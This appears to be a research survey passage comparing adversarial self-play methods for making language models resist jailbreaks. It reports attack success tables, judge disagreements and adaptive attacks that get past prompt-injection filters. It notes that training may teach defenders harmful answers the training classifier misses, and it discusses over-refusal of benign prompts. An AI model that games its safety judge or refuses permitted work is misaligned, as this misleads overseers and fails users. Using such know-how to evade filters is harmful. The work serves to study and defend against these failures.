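Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame all produced defenders that were much harder to attack than the models they started from. Those models were small instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All three projects took their training seeds from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful and benign requests, and tested on many of the same benchmarks. WildGuardTest, HarmBench, DAN and the harmful part of WildJailbreak measure attack success, mostly with disguised prompts that other people wrote or generated in advance. The benign prompts in XSTest and WildJailbreak look suspicious, so they measure how often a defender refuses harmless requests.

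### What self-play did to the attacker

Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another by self-play, then used GPT-4o to sort their attacks into 35 known tactics. The first attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The first attacker also kept writing variations on a "disinformation campaign", whatever seed it received, and the share of its rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to about 60%.

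Against a fixed defender, an attacker that has found one successful trick gains little by looking for another. In self-play, the defender learns to resist the trick, so the attacker has reason to look for others. Equilibrium doesn't require this variety, because in the idealised game an equilibrium attacker can send the same prompt every time, as long as no other prompt would do better. The variety therefore comes from the training process, and a run that ended closer to equilibrium might show less of it.

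Self-play without the attacker's private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, even less varied than those from training against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. The original model's perplexity was 24.7 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender. They treat the higher perplexity as a sign of novelty, although clumsy or garbled wording would also raise it.

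### What self-play did to the defender

Liu and colleagues trained another defender on a fixed set of attacks to find out whether the defender benefits from a changing opponent. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B. WildGuard was the judge in training and on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, while the DAN scores use that benchmark's predefined labels. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers in ordinary conversation to those of a reference model. "Chat data" means extra fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

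| Defender | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Static attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Static attacks and chat data | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
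| Self-play and chat data | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

With chat data, self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak by 13 percentage points more than static training did, but made no difference on DAN. It also led to slightly more refusals of benign prompts. Training time doesn't explain the advantage, since the two methods with chat data took almost the same time on Llama 3.1-8B.

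The drop in conversational quality without chat data probably comes from the private reasoning format. Self-play without that format or chat data scored 37.7% on AlpacaEval 2, with an attack success rate of only 30.8% on WildJailbreak. This fits Wen and colleagues' decision not to require the format from MAGIC's defender. Without private reasoning, however, Llama 3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full system.

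Liu and colleagues also tested their defenders against three attack methods that played no part in training.

| Starting model | X-Teaming, before and after | PAIR, before and after | AutoDAN, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

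GPT-4o was the judge for X-Teaming and HarmBench's own classifier was the judge for the other two, so the gains don't depend on WildGuard's verdicts. But the "before" figures are for the original models, so the comparison shows that training helped but not whether self-play helped more than training against static attacks would have.

### MAGIC's results depend on the judge

On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced attack success on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam's released model. On WildJailbreak, MAGIC reduced it from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. The MAGIC defender still answered 96.8% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts and 94.5% of XSTest's, and its AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed. Qwen2.5-14B lost more, with its AlpacaEval 2 score falling from 38.1% to 31.0% and the share of benign XSTest prompts it answered falling from 93.6% to 88.8%.

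Qwen3Guard supplied the reward in MAGIC's training and also judged these tests. Wen and colleagues ran some further tests with GPT-4o as the judge. One of these used HarmBench's plain harmful requests, so the two judges can be compared on the same 320 requests, with Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model.

| Defender | Attack success according to Qwen3Guard | Attack success according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
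| Original model | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges agree about the original model but disagree widely about the trained ones. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring, but a judge that was stricter across the board should also have found more failures in the original model. A more worrying explanation is that training taught the defenders to give harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses. Self-RedTeam's defender shows a similar gap even though it trained with WildGuard, so safety classifiers may miss some of the same harmful answers. The two tests also used different software, which could account for part of the gap. MAGIC does better than Self-RedTeam under either judge, but the improvement over the original model is much smaller under GPT-4o.

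MAGIC helped least in multi-turn conversations. Wen and colleagues took 158 harmful requests, prepared ten X-Teaming strategies for each, and counted a request as a successful attack if any of its ten strategies worked within three turns. Attack success was 94.9% against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. MAGIC blocked all ten strategies for only about 15 more requests than the original model did. Of the individual strategies, 43.0% worked against MAGIC, compared with 50.7% before training. MAGIC's safety theorem covers single replies, so it gives little reason to expect better results over several turns.

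### Has MAGIC's game reached an equilibrium?

Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at several points in training and tested every attacker against every defender on 320 HarmBench requests. The attackers improved at first, but the defenders quickly adapted, and later attackers made less and less progress. Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium.

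A second cross-evaluation makes this doubtful. Two attackers each rewrote 600 harmful WildJailbreak requests once, and GPT-4o judged the answers of five defenders.

| Defender | Success of untrained attacker (Qwen2.5-7B) | Success of MAGIC's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| MAGIC's defender | 10.5% | 9.0% |

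MAGIC's attacker beat the untrained one against every defender except the one it had trained with. The difference there was 1.5 points, which is only nine requests and could be chance. But at equilibrium, an attacker must do as well against its defender as any other attacker could, and MAGIC's attacker had no clear advantage over the untrained one. AutoDAN-turbo did find weaknesses in the same kind of defender, succeeding on 54.7% of HarmBench requests, though it made many attempts per request. Progress probably stopped because MAGIC's attacker had stopped finding weaknesses, even though many remained.

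### Why AdvGame swaps the rewards

On a harmful seed, AdvGame's judge favors a "deflection", an answer that engages with the user and redirects them without giving the harmful information. The judge's instructions for harmful seeds give an excellent deflection 8 to 10 out of 10, a bare refusal 3 to 5, and either unreadable text or a direct answer 0 to 2. On a benign seed, the judge favors the answer that complies more fully.

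Paulus and colleagues swap the attacker's rewards because gibberish would otherwise count as a win for the attacker. They argue that with zero-sum payoffs, training would not get close to the real equilibrium and the defender would not become robust. The illustrative scores below are for a harmful seed, where the attacker with swapped rewards earns the score for compliance.

| Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score if zero-sum | Attacker's score if swapped |
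|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The objection to zero-sum payoffs is much weaker for MAGIC's reward. Suppose the judge labels gibberish as safe and as not a refusal. Leaving aside the format bonus, MAGIC's attacker then gets −0.5 for causing gibberish on a harmful seed and +1.5 for causing a harmful answer. On a benign seed, gibberish counts as a correct reply, so the attacker gets −1.5, its worst result. Self-RedTeam's reward has the same structure. Both systems avoid the problem because their judges don't measure the quality of an answer, so a defender can also earn the full reward for a useless reply to a benign request.

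### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues compared the main version of AdvGame with the original models and Self-RedTeam. They used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were harmful. Arena-Hard measures usefulness on difficult requests.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1-8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
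| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Benign XSTest prompts answered | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |
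| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

Qwen did well on almost every measure. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8%, and its AlpacaEval 2 score slipped from 29.9% to 27.6%. Llama also stayed useful, but it refused almost a third of WildJailbreak's benign prompts and remained vulnerable to DAN. Paulus and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's weaker attacker, which they think produced too few convincing benign prompts in the style of jailbreaks. If so, a weak attacker can make a defender less helpful as well as less safe.

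AdvGame and MAGIC both faced PAIR, TAP and GCG on HarmBench, each alongside the original Qwen2.5-7B and Self-RedTeam's released model.

| Attack method | MAGIC paper: original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame paper: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

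AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam is large against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts like those in AdvGame's training, but disappears against GCG, whose strings are often unreadable. Comparing AdvGame directly with MAGIC is risky because the attack settings differed, and GCG's success rate against the same original model was 18 points higher in one paper than in the other.

AdvGame's attacker was also useful. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 11.3% against AdvGame's defender.

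### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Each project also trained a defender without a learning opponent. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak. Where the papers allow a comparison, the number in brackets is the share of benign WildJailbreak prompts that the defender answered.

| System | Opponent that doesn't learn new attacks | Result | Result with a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
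| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B with chat data | Static set of attacks | 50.5% (98.8%) | 37.2% (96.9%) |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen attacker, already fine-tuned on example attacks | 12.7% (91.6%) | 19.8% (96.8%) |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | Attacker that learns only the output format | 16.6% | 8.5% |

In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the learning attacker produced a safer defender than the frozen one did. In MAGIC, the frozen attacker produced the safer defender, but that defender was less helpful. It answered 81.2% of XSTest's benign prompts, compared with 94.5% for the full system, and scored 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.2%. The pattern was stronger with Llama 3.1-8B, where attack success on WildJailbreak was 2.8% with the frozen attacker and 28.1% with the learning one. The defenders answered 68.0% and 95.6% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, respectively.

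The three fixed opponents weren't equally strong, which may explain the disagreement. Fine-tuning had already taught MAGIC's frozen attacker 20 ways of disguising a request. This fine-tuning also made a difference when the attacker could learn during the game. Wen and colleagues found that without it, the Qwen defender answered 88.8% of benign XSTest prompts, about halfway between the results with the frozen attacker and with the full system.

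They also trained a defender without an attacker, using only plain harmful and benign requests. It answered 99.6% of the benign prompts in XSTest, which are plainly worded, but only 49.6% of those in WildJailbreak, which look like jailbreaks. So practice on disguised benign requests seems essential, whether or not the attacker that writes them is still learning.

MAGIC's ablation can't show whether a learning attacker improves the trade-off between safety and helpfulness or only moves the defender to another point on the same trade-off. A defender can always make attacks succeed less often by refusing more prompts. When Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA, a separate method, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the defender answered only 11.2% of the benign prompts. A fair test would train several MAGIC defenders with each kind of attacker, vary the penalty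 for refusing benign prompts, and compare attack success rates between defenders that answer the same share of benign prompts.

### How much credit does the solution concept deserve?

The three systems differ in far more than their solution concepts.

| Feature | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated concept | Nash | Subgame-perfect | Nash |
| Weights of attacker and defender | Shared | Separate | Separate |
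| Attacker's preparation | None | Fine-tuning on example attacks | None, but the Llama attacker starts with its safety training removed |
| Training judge | WildGuard labels | Qwen3Guard labels | A larger general model that compares two answers |
| Preferred reply to a harmful request | Safe refusal | Safe refusal | Deflection |
| Attacker's main payoff | Negative of defender's | Negative of defender's | Swapped |
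| Penalty β for leaving the reference model | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |

The choices in the other rows don't follow from the one in the first. Developers could use separate weights and still aim for Nash equilibrium, or prepare an attacker with example attacks under any of the concepts. The labels in the first row also exaggerate the difference, because AdvGame's theory solves the defender's problem separately for each prompt, which is close to the condition that MAGIC calls subgame-perfect.

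AdvGame's ablations on Qwen2.5-7B suggest how much the practical details can matter.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current weights generate the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Self-RedTeam, for comparison | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

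The full AdvGame system generates its training text from a running average of recent weights, which makes learning steadier. Without the average, attack success on WildJailbreak rises by 41 points, five times the effect of stopping the attacker from learning. AdvGame then does worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still has separate models and swapped rewards.

Paulus and colleagues report no run that changes only the payoffs from zero-sum to swapped. The closest is a version of AdvGame that learns from numerical scores with the same kind of algorithm as MAGIC. Its attack success was 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, better than Self-RedTeam on all three. But that version also has separate weights and a different judge, so the improvement can't be credited to the payoffs.

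The running average that greatly helps the main version harms the version with numerical scores, raising its attack success on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%. The effect of changing one feature may therefore depend on the rest of the system.

Papers also use different judges, which makes their results harder to compare. Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-7B defender has an attack success rate on WildGuardTest of 17.9% in its own paper (judged by WildGuard), 22.0% in AdvGame's (GPT-4o) and 25.5% in MAGIC's (Qwen3Guard). The judge may not explain the whole spread, because the Self-RedTeam paper averages over several training runs while the other two tested the released model. Still, the 7.6-point spread for this one defender is much larger than the gap between MAGIC's 2.3% and AdvGame's 1.2%.

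These experiments give good evidence that training on generated attacks makes small models safer, and weaker evidence that the attacker should keep learning. They give no real evidence that one solution concept works better than another.

### An experiment that would isolate the concept

A controlled comparison would keep the starting models, the attacker's preparation, the judge, the update rule and the number of defender training examples the same. Only the features that distinguish the concepts would change:

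- For Nash equilibrium, the defender trains only on prompts from the current attacker, and both sides update at the same rate.
- For subgame-perfect equilibrium, half of the defender's prompts come from other sources, such as old attackers, random rewrites and requests written by people. This approximates the demand for a best reply to every prompt.
- For Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender leading, the attacker trains until it stops improving before each defender update.
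- For Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker leading, the defender trains until it stops improving before each attacker update.

An experiment that uses MAGIC's reward might find no difference between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the two require the same replies if every prompt has a reply that earns the maximum. The payoffs of the two-prompt game (+1 for a helpful answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an unsafe answer) would make the required replies differ. Researchers could begin with zero-sum payoffs and then repeat the experiment with swapped ones. In the swapped version, a Stackelberg leader's update must also account for how the leader's change affects the follower's response.

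Researchers should mainly measure how the defenders handle prompts that no attacker used in training, since Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium differ on those prompts. They would need to sample many answers to each prompt, because a Nash defender may be unsafe only occasionally. They should also train a fresh attacker against each finished defender to estimate its exploitability, use judges that had no part in training, and have people check some of the verdicts. Comparing defenders that answer the same share of benign prompts would prevent a cautious defender from looking better than it is.

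Running each combination of four procedures and two payoff structures five times would take 40 runs. If each run reached AdvGame's limit of 48 hours on 16 GPUs, the total would be about 31,000 GPU-hours. To use less compute, researchers could start with a game that has a few hundred fixed prompts and a handful of possible replies to each. They could calculate its equilibria exactly and check whether each procedure approaches the one it is designed to find.

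If the defender with the wider range of prompts turned out safer on unused prompts, researchers would still need another control before crediting subgame perfection. They would need to train another defender on the same mixture of prompts, but with an attacker that never learns. If that defender did equally well, the benefit would come from the variety of the prompts, and developers could get it without solving a game.

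## Does an equilibrium attacker make a good test?

A tester needs an attacker that is optimal against the defender that training actually produced, including its mistakes. An equilibrium attacker is optimal against an equilibrium defender, so it may not exploit those mistakes. Testing may therefore require training a fresh attacker, even when the original run trained one together with the defender.

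In the two-prompt game, the defender can only refuse or do harm on $p_1$. The other prompt, $p_2$, asks how to clear a blocked drain. Suppose training produces a defender that always refuses $p_1$ but answers $p_2$ unsafely 60% of the time and helpfully 40% of the time. The equilibrium attacker always sends $p_1$, so it gets a refusal every time and finds nothing wrong. An attacker that best-responds to this defender sends $p_2$, and the defender's average payoff is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$. The value of the game is 0, so the defender's exploitability is 0.2.

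An equilibrium attacker that randomises can also make good and bad defenders score the same. In the hidden-purpose game, it chooses the harmful purpose half the time, so every defender averages 0. Even a defender that always refuses averages 0, though it would lose every round to an attacker that always chose the benign purpose.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a near-equilibrium player wins from a weak opponent. It got 30% of the maximum possible winnings in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, and 87% in Liar's Dice. Attackers trained against the weak player itself reached about 93% of the exact best response's score in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice.

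Under MAGIC's reward, almost any attacker may count as an equilibrium attacker. If every prompt has a reply that earns the defender 1.5, an ideal defender always earns 1.5, and no prompt is better for the attacker than any other. Ignoring the format bonus, an attacker that copies the seed unchanged then qualifies just as well as one that can produce every jailbreak. In practice, Wen and colleagues train the attacker against the current frozen defender instead of an ideal one, so it does learn from real mistakes, but later defender updates may fix those mistakes and introduce others.

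### Testing a frozen defender

Once developers freeze the defender, only the attacker can still adapt. Timbers and colleagues point out that fixing one player's policy turns the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, which ordinary reinforcement learning can address. The tester doesn't need to choose between Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium at this stage. In symbols, the exploitability of a defender $\pi_D$ in a zero-sum game with value $v$ is

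$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_D)=v-\min_{\pi_A}u_D(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

In a single exchange, the attacker gains nothing by randomizing over prompts, so it looks for the one prompt on which the defender does worst.

Calculating a single defender's exploitability requires the game's value $v$, which nobody knows for a realistic red-teaming game. A tester can therefore report the worst average payoff that the search found, but usually not how far it lies below $v$. For a pair of policies, the tester can add up the two players' exploitabilities without knowing $v$, because one side's value is the negative of the other's and the two cancel.

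### Lost reward and unsafe answers

Exploitability measures lost reward, so it can be low even when some answers are unsafe. The table covers different shares of unsafe answers to $p_2$, with all remaining answers assumed helpful.

| Unsafe answers to $p_2$ | Defender's average on $p_2$ | Exploitability | Prompt chosen to minimise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.2 | $p_2$ |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Either |
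| 30% | +0.4 | 0 | $p_1$ |

When half of the defender's answers to $p_2$ are unsafe, its exploitability is still 0. When 30% are unsafe, a search that minimises reward avoids $p_2$, even though no other prompt draws unsafe answers. A tester could instead give the attacker a payoff of 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for anything else. The search would then choose $p_2$ in all three cases and report the true rates of 60%, 50% and 30%.

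MAGIC's reward could cause the same problem. A defender gets 0.5 for safely refusing a benign request, but averages 0.6 on a harmful request that it answers unsafely 30% of the time and refuses otherwise. An attacker that could choose its own requests would therefore send the benign one, and the test would reveal excessive refusals but miss the unsafe answers.

Counting only unsafe answers has the opposite weakness, because a defender that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one kind of adaptive search succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against the earlier Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered only 56.1%. After allowing for this difference, the success rates were 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5, so much of the older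 model's advantage came from refusing more often. With a kind of attack that needs fewer resources, the gap remained among the prompts that the models answered, and the study treats this as a real loss of robustness.

Testers should therefore report the average reward and the unsafe-response rate separately, along with the share of benign prompts that the defender answers.

### What a failed search shows

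Whatever attacker $\hat\pi_A$ a search finds, the best possible attacker does at least as well. It follows that

$$v-u_D(\hat\pi_A,\pi_D)\;\le\;v-\min_{\pi_A}u_D(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

The search gives a lower bound on exploitability. If it finds no attack that pushes the defender's payoff below the value of the game, the bound is 0 or less, which is uninformative because every defender's exploitability is at least 0.

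Timbers and colleagues' chess experiment shows that a failed search for an attack can be weak evidence of a strong defender. They trained attackers against several saved versions of a chess program. The attackers learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or later. Yet the program was weak by the standards of chess engines and couldn't beat the engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the search failed because the attacker never won a game early on, so it had no successes to learn from. An attacker model has the same problem if the defender refuses all its early prompts.

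Lanier and colleagues can use simulated payoffs alone to certify how close a solution is to equilibrium, but their certificate covers only the solution their method returns, within the pools of policies the method has built.

Random sampling can also make a defender look safer or less safe than it is. If 300 replies to a prompt are all safe, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of replies to that prompt are unsafe, but this gives no information about other prompts. Now suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each prompt draws an unsafe reply 1% of the time. About ten prompts will succeed, and each will appear to work every time. The tester has to sample new replies to the successful prompts before using their success rate as evidence of a lower bound.

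### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is a simpler setting for these questions because the rules determine who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days, and with enough search it plays far better than any human. Idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which gave some reason to expect that KataGo would have few serious weaknesses.

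Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. So that it would win some games early on, they started it against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. When they added a rule to KataGo to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But after a new round of training, the adversary could exploit another weakness by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones.

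The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits" per move (a measure of how much KataGo searches before it plays). When KataGo used ten million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it is far from an equilibrium player. It wins because it best-responds to KataGo in particular, exploiting a weakness that years of games against strong players had not exposed.

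KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. After further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, even when that program used 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training an adversary and training the defender. The third was to train a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer.

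| Defence | Games lost to known adversaries | Games lost to a new or retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | None to the original | 91% at 512 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% to the original, at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The new adversary in the first row used 6% as much compute as its defender, and the one in the second row used less than 5%.

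The nine-round defence also shows how one failed search can mislead. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help. Someone who ran only this search might have concluded that extra visits had almost removed the weakness. But the adversary from the final round, which used 26% as much computing as the defender, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight also did fairly badly against their own defenders. The final adversary could beat all of those defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries got stuck in training.

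Exploitability alone is a crude measure in a game like this. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. Tseng and colleagues therefore also consider how much computing an attacker needs. The defences did make attacks take more computing, but still far less than training the defender. A language-model developer could similarly report attack success after different numbers of queries, for instance 10, 100 and 1,000.

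### Fixed and adaptive tests of language models

A fixed test uses the same prepared attacks on every defender, while an adaptive test searches for attacks on the defender being tested. Fixed tests take little compute and are easy to repeat, but a defender can pass one by learning to recognise those particular attacks. Paulus and colleagues report both kinds of test on their Qwen defender. HarmBench's prepared prompts, which other researchers had optimised against other models, succeeded less than a fifth as often as GCG run directly against the defender.

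*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads while working). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, used a lot of compute, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence that had let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark let through 96% of the adapted attacks. They checked successful attacks by hand, because a search can find mistakes in the judge as well as in the defender.

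The gap is smaller in some other studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, the study ran them on only 40 cases per model. It chose cases that were vulnerable, which may exaggerate the difference.

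Even a small search can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompt-injection defences for agents. A language model proposed new attacks after seeing only how often earlier ones had succeeded, and had six attempts to improve each attack. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

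The choice of search method can matter as much as the budget. Against another filter, DataFilter, Ma and colleagues' method succeeded 33.4% of the time, while the best of four earlier adaptive methods reached 5.7% with the same number of trials. A tester using only the earlier methods would have had a valid lower bound, but one far below the actual risk. An adaptive method can also do worse than a fixed attack. Ma and colleagues' method did so against some weak defences, partly because they required every new attack to differ from the ones the method started from. Since each result is a lower bound, testers should use the highest.

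Making more attempts doesn't make up for a lack of feedback. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, campaigns of 50,000 static attempts had confirmed success rates of at most 0.2%, far below those of the adaptive attacks.

### How access changes the result

A tester may have the defender's weights, only the probabilities of its outputs, or only the outputs themselves. Knowing how the defence works also helps. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that depends partly on a hidden step, and succeeded 76% of the time without being told how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Against PIGuard, they received the filter's confidence scores as feedback and succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 28.0% for Ma and colleagues. The agents and search methods also differed, so better feedback may explain only part of that gap.

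A test that limits the attacker's access isn't necessarily a good guide to real attackers with limited access, because they can learn from someone else's search. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team beat an unaffiliated KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Human attackers can also find attacks that automated searches miss. On a selected set of language-model tests, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The competition had over 500 participants, so this doesn't mean that a typical person is better than the search.

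Some defences held up fairly well in Ma and colleagues' tests. These limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Two of them, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from and restrict its use, so rewording an attack shouldn't help if the restrictions are correct. Reasoning from the restrictions can put an upper limit on what attackers achieve, which a search for attacks can't do. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks more than any other defence did.

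These results apply only to the version the testers froze. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the overall attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. A developer who relied on the Fable 5 result after the update would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of three.
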